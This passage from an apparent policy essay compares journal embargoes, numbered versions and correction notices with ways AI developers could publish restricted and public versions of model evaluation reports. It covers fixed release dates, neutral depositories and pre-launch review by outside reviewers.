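Preprint servers commonly number successive drafts, keep the old ones online and link to the journal article once it appears. Publishers and repositories also use DOIs, permanent identifiers that lead to a document even if its web address changes. When a journal finds a mistake after publication, it normally issues a dated correction notice that describes the mistake and is linked to the article. If the mistake invalidates the paper's findings, the journal retracts the paper but usually leaves the text available, clearly marked as retracted.

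These systems can miss free copies. A correction to the version of record doesn't automatically change a manuscript that an author uploaded to a university website, so a reader there may never learn of the correction. PEER had a different problem, because some of the files that publishers sent it were only a cover sheet and others contained the reviewers' comments. Its software checked that each file was technically sound but didn't check what was in it.

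### What evaluation reports could borrow

Nobody seems to have proposed journal embargoes and article versions as a model for evaluation reports, so the comparison below is an inference from how publishing works. No developer has tested it.

| | Journal article | Evaluation report |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for restricting the fuller text | Subscription income | Safety, security, the law or trade secrets |
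| Who can read it at first | Subscribers and anyone who buys it | People chosen by the developer or named in a law |
| When everyone can read an equivalent | A date set in advance, now often the day of publication | Often no date, sometimes never |
| What the free or public version lacks | Editing and layout | Evidence, methods or whole incidents |
| Who can compare the versions | Anyone with access to both | A few readers under confidentiality agreements |
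| Who sets the rules | Funders and publishers | Mostly the developer, with some limits in law |

Four journal publishing practices would be easy to apply to evaluation reports: a fixed end date for the embargo, a label on every version, a link between versions, and a statement of what differs. The statement matters more for evaluation reports than for articles because "public version" has no standard meaning. A public version might leave out one virus's name or most of the evidence.

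Suppose a developer launches a model on 2 March. On the first page of its report, it could label the text public version 1.0 and name the matching restricted version, which a government institute and an outside reviewer have read. It could also state there that the restricted version adds nine pages on elicitation, four test questions and a supplier's name, and that the scores and conclusions are the same in both. The developer could promise to publish the elicitation pages by 2 September and explain that the questions will stay private while the test is in use.

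If the developer later finds that it miscalculated a score, it could issue version 1.1 with a dated notice giving the old and new figures, and leave version 1.0 online. METR had to write two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to make clear which text it was judging. Numbered versions would have made METR's job easier and would also let readers see whether criticism had led to a change.

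Another option is to let someone other than the publisher control the release, as PEER did. Publishers sent manuscripts to a central archive run by a French research institute. The archive held each one until its embargo ended, then passed it automatically to the repositories. The project also invited more than 11,800 authors to deposit manuscripts themselves, and only 170 did. People who agree in principle to share a text may still not do it.

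A developer could likewise deposit the withheld parts of a report with a neutral body, which would publish them on the agreed date unless the developer gave it a good reason to wait. With Anthropic's hashes for undisclosed software flaws, by contrast, the company still decides when to reveal each document.

Automatic release would suit passages that a developer withholds for commercial reasons or until it has fixed a weakness. The most hazardous biological details should not have an automatic release date.

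The press embargo may be the better arrangement for reviewers. Anthropic's policy gives an external reviewer 30 days to comment after the company has made its decision. A developer could instead send the reviewer the report a few weeks before launch, on condition that the reviewer publishes nothing until launch day. Buyers and journalists would then have an independent opinion as soon as they could use the model. As with a press embargo, the developer would decide when the review was published but not what the reviewer wrote.

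### Where the comparison stops

A journal embargo protects revenue, so a mistake about its length costs money, which is in principle replaceable. The deadlines that software researchers use and the H5N1 dispute are closer precedents for safety redactions, because in both cases people withheld information for fear that someone would use it to do harm.

Access to the full text also differs, because ordinary readers can't buy the restricted version of an evaluation report. A reader who suspects that an accepted manuscript leaves something out can buy the version of record or find it in a library. The price may be unreasonable, but the publisher doesn't ask why they want it or make them sign a confidentiality agreement.

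The accepted manuscript and the published article report the same findings, so a reader of the free manuscript can judge the conclusion. Evidence that readers manage well with accepted manuscripts therefore does not support releasing a public report that leaves out test results.

The comparison works best for commercial redactions, because AI developers, like publishers, warn of harm to their business. Publishers said for years that free copies would destroy subscriptions, but when asked for evidence, they could offer a one-question survey and a study of how long articles stay in use. A regulator could ask a developer who makes a similar claim for an example of a past disclosure that did measurable commercial harm. It could also require the developer to publish text it had redacted for commercial reasons after a fixed period, starting with models it no longer sells, and see whether any harm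 follows.
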